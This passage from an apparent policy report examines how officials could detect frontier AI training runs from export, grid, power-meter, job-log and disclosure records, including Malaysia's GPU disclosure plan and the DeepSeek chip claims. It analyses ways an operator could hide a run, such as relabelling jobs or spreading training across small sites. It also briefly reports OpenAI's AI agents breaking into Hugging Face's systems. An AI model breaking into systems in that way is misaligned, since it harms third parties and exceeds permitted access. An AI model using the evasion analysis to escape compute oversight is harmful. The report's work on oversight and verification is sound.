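| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | The following calendar year | Only as national totals, later still |

Grid requests come so early partly because connections are slow. Mondaq's *The DATA Act Of 2026 And The Future Of Data Center Development* cites a House hearing where connecting new facilities was said to take five to ten years. PJM expects its proposed one-year study to be twice as fast as its current process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), so a study presumably takes about two years now. PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications under the new process until late November 2027. Faster connections would help developers but give officials less warning.

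Senator Tom Cotton's proposed DATA Act could make sites without a grid connection more common. According to Mondaq, the bill would exempt off-grid power systems from federal interconnection requirements and reliability standards. These sites would still need state and local permits, which would become the main early evidence of them.

Other records begin only when the run starts. Suppose a 90-day run lasts from January 1 to March 31, 2027. The cloud provider can count chip-hours from the first day, and the utility has a full month's reading in early February. The EIA would collect the site's 2027 electricity use during 2028, so even an official with access to that figure would get it at least nine months after the run ended.

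### The US reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training activities to the government, including planned ones. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

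The order required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. An official who had both this report and the one on a planned training run could have compared the run with the cluster's reported location and operations per second, without estimating either from cooling equipment or megawatts. The order didn't require electricity data, but an official with the address could have asked the utility for it.

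In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this into a quarterly report. Companies would have had to include any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that was above the thresholds. The bureau believed the proposal would affect no more than 15 companies. Officials would usually have learned of a run before it began, which none of the records in the table would allow.

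Each threshold also covered some cases the other missed. A company with 75,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had no cluster above 10^20 operations per second to report. If it used both sites for one run of more than 10^26 operations, it would still have had to report the run. But the proposal would not have given officials meter readings or job logs to check the company's figures against.

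The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal duty has since replaced it.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is trying to collect chip, location and power data together. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that companies planning data centers would have to disclose each center's operator and location and the number of GPUs they bring into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the disclosures would also include electricity use and that US authorities could ask the Malaysian government for confirmation. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, 55 of which are operating.

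The aim is to catch companies that import chips for a Malaysian data center and then send them elsewhere. Suppose an operator declares 50,000 H100s. With servers and cooling, these would need about 69 MW at full load. Large AI sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so the official would expect an average of 41 to 55 MW. If the site drew only 20 MW, many of the chips would probably be elsewhere, in storage, or idle.

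A smaller diversion would not show. An average draw of 50 MW could come from 50,000 H100s at 72% of full load or from 45,000 at 80%, so 5,000 chips could be missing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chip models also differ in power and that imported chips may sit uninstalled for a long time. A reliable count would require physical audits or a way to track each chip. Johari hasn't said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or accept inspections.

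The plan has since narrowed, and operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). At a site that also ran other chips, the official couldn't tell how much of the electricity the declared ones used. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, so the duty is not yet law.

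Malaysia's government also lacks the records needed to check the declarations. An analyst told The Straits Times that operators previously did not have to disclose their customers, and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Johari wants to examine companies' shipping manifests to find out whether chips have left the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

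The United States and Malaysia each have part of the information needed to find a diverted shipment. On December 1, Johari asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, as The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The Commerce Department should soon have much of this list from license applications and the monthly reports that its November 2026 rule requires. US confidentiality law may limit what the department can share, and it would have no electricity readings from Malaysia.

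### The case for and against a joint register

A joint register would have one entry for each large site, listing its address, owner, tenants, chips by type, grid connection, on-site generators and electricity use. Proposals in Congress would require disclosure of some of this information. Senate bill S. 3852 would require public reports on data centers' past and expected utility use, their land purchases and leases, and their agreements with utilities, according to Congress Docket. An amendment published by Senator Durbin's office would require operators to report energy and water use to their states.

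The greatest benefit would be that each entry lists the chip models, which an official may now have to infer from a site's opening date. Officials could also find mismatches more easily, such as a warehouse with 20,000 chips and almost no electricity, or a 100 MW site with no declared chips.

Security is the most serious objection. A spy or saboteur who obtained the register would learn where the most valuable computing equipment is, who uses it and what supplies its power. Much of this is already public, since Epoch AI publishes the locations and estimated capacities of many large data centers. But exact chip counts, tenants and electrical details would be much more useful to an attacker than estimates from satellite images, and one breach of the register would expose all of them.

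Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor could use a developer's chip count to judge how soon it could train its next model, and a landowner who saw a developer's plans could raise the price. These are good reasons not to publish the entries, as S. 3852 would do for land deals, but weaker reasons to keep them from officials, who already handle equally sensitive details in export licenses. The analyst quoted by The Straits Times recommends a secure, confidential channel through which Malaysian operators could report.

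Companies would probably resist more if officials could use their answers for enforcement. The strict confidentiality of Form EIA-872 gives a company less reason to refuse or to answer as narrowly as possible. If Congress allowed other agencies to use the same answers, officials could see answers about individual sites, but companies might give worse data or sue. Two separate collections would avoid this, but some companies would have to answer similar questions twice.

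The paperwork should be affordable. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA estimates 1,400 responses to its survey would take 12,200 hours and cost about $1.16 million a year, or roughly $830 per data center. Monthly updates on chips and tenants would cost more, but still very little for a site worth billions of dollars.

For frontier training, a narrow register would provide most of the benefit while exposing less information. It could cover sites of 50 MW or more, the threshold PJM already uses, and omit cloud customers' personal details and anyone renting only a few chips. Officials could look up only one site at a time, and the system would log every search, so that no user could copy the whole database. The register would miss smaller sites, including many that could contribute to a distributed run.

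Even complete entries would contain only slow electricity readings and evidence of capacity. To include evidence of training, the register would also need advance declarations like those required under the 2023 order and a way to check them against job logs or faster power measurements.

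## Judging whether a particular training run is under way

Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying AI agreements into three tasks: confirming that declared computing is what the operator claims, checking that known data centers do nothing undeclared, and finding undeclared data centers. An official looking for a training run faces three matching cases, each of which changes different records: a known developer may be training openly, a group inside that developer may be running an undeclared job on its existing chips, or an unknown operator may have built a new site.

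| Record | Known developer training openly | Undeclared job on existing chips | Unknown operator with a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licenses and customs entries | Change only if the run needs new chips | No change | Show new chips, perhaps under an unfamiliar name |
| Permits and satellite images | Change only if the run needs a new building | No change | Show cleared land, cooling equipment and generators |
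| Grid connection | Changes only if the run needs more power | No change | Shows a new request, unless the site generates its own power |
| Monthly electricity | Rises if the chips were new or idle | Hardly changes if the chips were already busy | Rises from almost nothing |
| Fast power readings | Usually show a regular rhythm | Show a new rhythm, unless other training masks it | Show a rhythm if someone has installed a meter |
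| Job logs and chip-hours | Show a declared job | Show a mislabeled job or unexplained hours | Stay with the operator or its cloud provider |

### A known developer training openly

When a developer announces a run, the official mainly wants to know whether the stated size and dates are right. Capacity records allow a partial check. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. If the developer declared a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP there over the same period, either it also used other sites or the declaration is wrong.

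The same check can't catch a declaration that is too low. A developer with 200,000 H100-equivalents could declare 10^26 FLOP and perform six times as much, and its permits and chip deliveries would be consistent with both figures. The official would need the job logs to tell which was correct.

Estimates of undeclared but well-known runs are also imprecise. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a duration of 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high figures give 5.7 × 10^26. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, but it is still large given that the run is finished and OpenAI is one of the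 most closely watched companies in the world.

### An undeclared job on existing chips

A group inside a large developer could start a frontier run without buying chips, applying for a permit or requesting more power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five percent of these, or 87,000, could perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the chips were already being used to run a chatbot, the site's electricity use would hardly change.

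The job would still leave traces inside the company. Someone has to take the chips away from other work, and the scheduling software records who has them. An auditor could compare the total with the declared uses:

**Unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − idle time − declared jobs**

This subtraction only works if the accounts are very accurate. At a developer with one million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 50,000 chips, enough for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The group could also label its job as an experiment or as inference, and then nothing would appear to be missing. Besides power meters, Baker and colleagues propose having physically secured chips repeat parts of the declared work to check whether the results match, but they expect that, for now, operators could evade this too.

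A fast power meter is most useful at a site that is only supposed to run inference, which is the kind of site Kimpson and colleagues designed their test for. At a site that already trains other models, the official expects to see regular patterns from training in the power draw, and a new run would add one more.

People may be the best source in this case. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which need no new technology and could expose any of the three kinds of run. They warn that whistleblower programs depend on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers to keep it going for months, so it would be hard to limit to two or three people. But the engineers may not know that the job was never declared.

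### An unknown operator with a new site

Building a new site creates the most records, and the earliest. To run 100,000 H100s, an operator needs about 138 MW, a large building, rows of cooling equipment, and a grid connection or its own power plant. Officials may have a year or more to find the site before training can start there. They can compare the chips delivered to the operator with the power and cooling at the site, as Malaysia plans to do.

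Officials may not recognize the name of a data center's operator, and they may have no legal way to get its job logs or meter its power supply. They could therefore know the site's size and opening date quite well and still have no evidence of training. The obvious next step is to find out who paid for the chips and who will use them.

This advantage disappears if the operator stays small. Satellite images are unreliable for sites below about 10 MW, and several million H100-equivalents have no publicly known owner. An operator that bought chips through resellers and installed them in ordinary buildings might leave no record that anyone would think to check.

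### How developers divide their computing capacity

An official who knows a developer's capacity might assume that most of it goes into training the next model. The available figures suggest otherwise.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports based on investor documents. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went into the final runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

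*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. The best figures for Anthropic come from its stock market filing, which Tom's Hardware analyzes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

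| Developer | Period | Inference for customers, share of all compute spending | Research and training, share of all compute spending | Final runs, share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 26% | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | – |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | – | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | – | – | 12.3% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% | – |

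Anthropic's 66% includes its own employees' use of Claude, which is inference, so it overstates the share for research and training. Free public access accounts for up to 7% of the total.

An official who assumed that all of a developer's chips were training one model could greatly overestimate the size of the run. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents did research and development in late 2025, and that 10% of that capacity went into final training runs, as in 2024. An average of about 87,000 would then have been training models for release. In 90 days they could perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while the whole fleet could perform 5.4 × 10^27, or 20 times as much.

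These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Reinforcement learning runs chips at a lower fraction of their peak speed than pretraining does, so the 40% in these examples would be too high for a run that consisted mostly of generating attempts.

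The way a developer divides its computing capacity between training, research and serving customers can also change quickly. In its filing, Anthropic describes its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split. Serving customers accounted for at most 44% of its computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, although the amount spent on it had more than doubled. Anthropic also links its recent revenue growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A large chip delivery is therefore better evidence of what a developer expected a year or more ago than of the run it is starting now.

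### Why a larger fleet may train a smaller model

OpenAI's models from 2025 show that training runs can even get smaller while a company's computing capacity grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that the final run for GPT-5 probably used less computation than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled over 2025.

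A change in training methods explains this. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for the later stages. Developers then found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get similar results with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

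OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes it lacked the time, the data and the capacity for experiments. OpenAI trained a smaller model and released it sooner. Its projected spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so it probably used more computation in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

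An official tracking chip deliveries in early 2025 would have had good reason to expect OpenAI's next flagship model to come from its largest training run yet, but it did not. The official can't simply assume that runs will keep getting smaller either, because Epoch AI expected the next generation to return to larger ones.

GPT-5 also shows that the size of a run depends on what is counted. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the computing behind the large model should then count toward the small one. A reporting rule that counted only the final run would leave out most of the computing that made the model possible.

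### Training spread over several sites

The capacity of one site also doesn't firmly limit the size of a run, because a developer can train one model at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an extreme example, a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Dedicated fiber-optic lines totaling 4,800 km would connect them.

Each site would have its own copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange and combine their results before starting the next batch, as groups of chips do within one building. Epoch AI estimates that processing a batch would take about five seconds. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. At worst, the exchanges would make the run 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million,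 less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Developers have already used this approach over shorter distances and at smaller scales. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Reinforcement learning is even easier to split across sites.

The smallest site in the 10 GW example has 300 MW, so an official could find every site. It would be harder to recognize that the sites are part of the same training run. An official who estimated the run's size from the smallest site alone would underestimate it by a factor of more than 30.

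The connection between the sites could help identify a training run spread across them. Each link in Epoch AI's example would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic data cable, and digging thousands of kilometers of trench requires permits in several states. A new high-capacity line between two data centers used by the same developer would be a reason to treat them as one site. But it would only show that they could train a model together, since companies also use such lines to move data and serve customers.

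Power readings might provide evidence of the run itself. If the sites exchange results after every batch, their power draw should rise and fall at the same rate. An official with fast meters at two sites could compare the recordings, although the five-second cycle in this example is too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' current test.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread out training mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. Someone could also spread out a run to hide it. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would be close to the smallest size analysts can recognize from above. Each site alone would need 900 days for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so an official looking at only one would dismiss it. Together they would need about 90 days, plus any time lost to slower connections.

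### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose officials install fast power meters at 500 data centers that have declared only inference, and five of them are secretly training. A test with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would find 4.8 of the five on average. It would also raise an alarm at 1% of the other 495, or about five sites. Only about half of the alarms would be right, even though the test is wrong about very few sites:

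**Share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)**

A detection rate of 87% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give 4.4 true alarms and 0.5 false ones, so about 90% of alarms would be right. The lower false-alarm rate matters much more than the lower detection rate because there are 99 sites that are not training for every one that is. If only one site were training, alarms would be less reliable in both versions.

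| Sites training, out of 500 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 1% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 49% |
| 5 | 87% | 0.1% | 4.4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 96% | 1% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 1 | 87% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |

Both pairs of rates come from Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. The 96% is for one five-minute recording with no disguise, and the 87% is for a full day against the most effective disguise. An official who ran the five-minute test all day at 495 honest sites would get about 1,400 false alarms, so only the longer test is usable in practice.

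Even that test may be less reliable than the table suggests. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but measured 0.15%. The true rate in their simulation could plausibly be as high as 0.44%, in which case about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct instead of 90%. The rate is also meant to cover a whole period of continuous monitoring. If officials restarted the test every morning, 495 honest sites would produce about 15 false alarms a month.

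Ordinary computing that resembles training could make the alarms even less reliable. Suppose ten of the honest sites ran inference in regular batches and the test mistook 97% of them for training sites, as some detection rules did in simulation. That would add almost ten false alarms, and only 30% of all alarms would then be correct. Officials could reduce the false alarms by asking operators about scheduled batch work and checking the answers against their job logs.

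An alarm is therefore a good reason to request records or inspect a site, but a weak basis for a penalty. The absence of an alarm is not conclusive either, because a test with a detection rate of 87% has about a 50% chance of missing at least one of the five sites.

### When the developer trains all the time

The calculation assumes that training is rare and forbidden at the monitored sites, but at a large developer's main campus it is normal. If the campus trains models almost every day, the test will raise an alarm whether or not someone has added an undeclared run, so the official learns almost nothing from the alarm.

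Kimpson and colleagues raise this problem for sites that are allowed to train below some limit, because their test would detect the permitted runs too. To work out which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is, an official would also need the site's total energy use, which gives only a weak upper bound if the operator is hiding something.

The official then has to find out which model the chips are training, for whom and with what permission, none of which can be learned from power readings. The job log should identify the model, although a dishonest operator could relabel it. If the developer rents its chips, the customer account shows who ordered the work, but a group inside the company has no separate account with the cloud provider. Permission matters only if a law or agreement requires it. US federal law doesn't, so most US developers have no list of permitted runs to compare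 with the logs.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provided an unusual test of these methods when it paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for a coming model, Astra, and announced the pause itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, cites early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

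Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point, while smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued. OpenAI later wrote that it restarted the large run on August 28, after meeting new safety and security requirements. In September it announced another pause, this time for its most capable models.

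Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release.

No power reading, satellite image or other outside record is publicly known to have shown either pause.

### What US officials said about DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a harder test, because US officials have made claims about its training that the company's own account doesn't support. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia could legally sell the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to China until October 2023.

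In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which US rules bar from China, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around those rules. The official didn't publish any evidence or say whether the attempts had succeeded. Nvidia disputed the claim about the chips, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

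DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough check on the size of the run. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion weights for each word fragment and that it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed would come to about 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek would therefore have achieved about a third of peak speed, which is plausible.

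This makes the reported chip-hours credible, provided the model and data figures are true. It doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, because the H800 and H100 have the same peak speed. The official's claim about large volumes of H100s and DeepSeek's account of the final run could also both be true, because DeepSeek's figure explicitly left out earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up 10–23% of its research computing, as at the three developers in Denain and Wu's comparison, the total would be 12–29 million chip-hours.

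Outside evidence would have been little help in finding this run. With servers and cooling, 2,048 such chips draw about 3 MW, well below the size at which analysts can reliably recognize a data center from above.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew. Two months earlier, after a press report that Blackwells had been smuggled to DeepSeek, Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the alleged scheme.

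Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the claim rests on shipping records, intercepted messages, a source inside the company or something else. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia would be a poor way to check it, because they don't show which chips a building contains, and DeepSeek also wants to install Huawei chips there. Delivery records with serial numbers could link particular Blackwells to DeepSeek, and job logs could then show whether it had trained the model on them.
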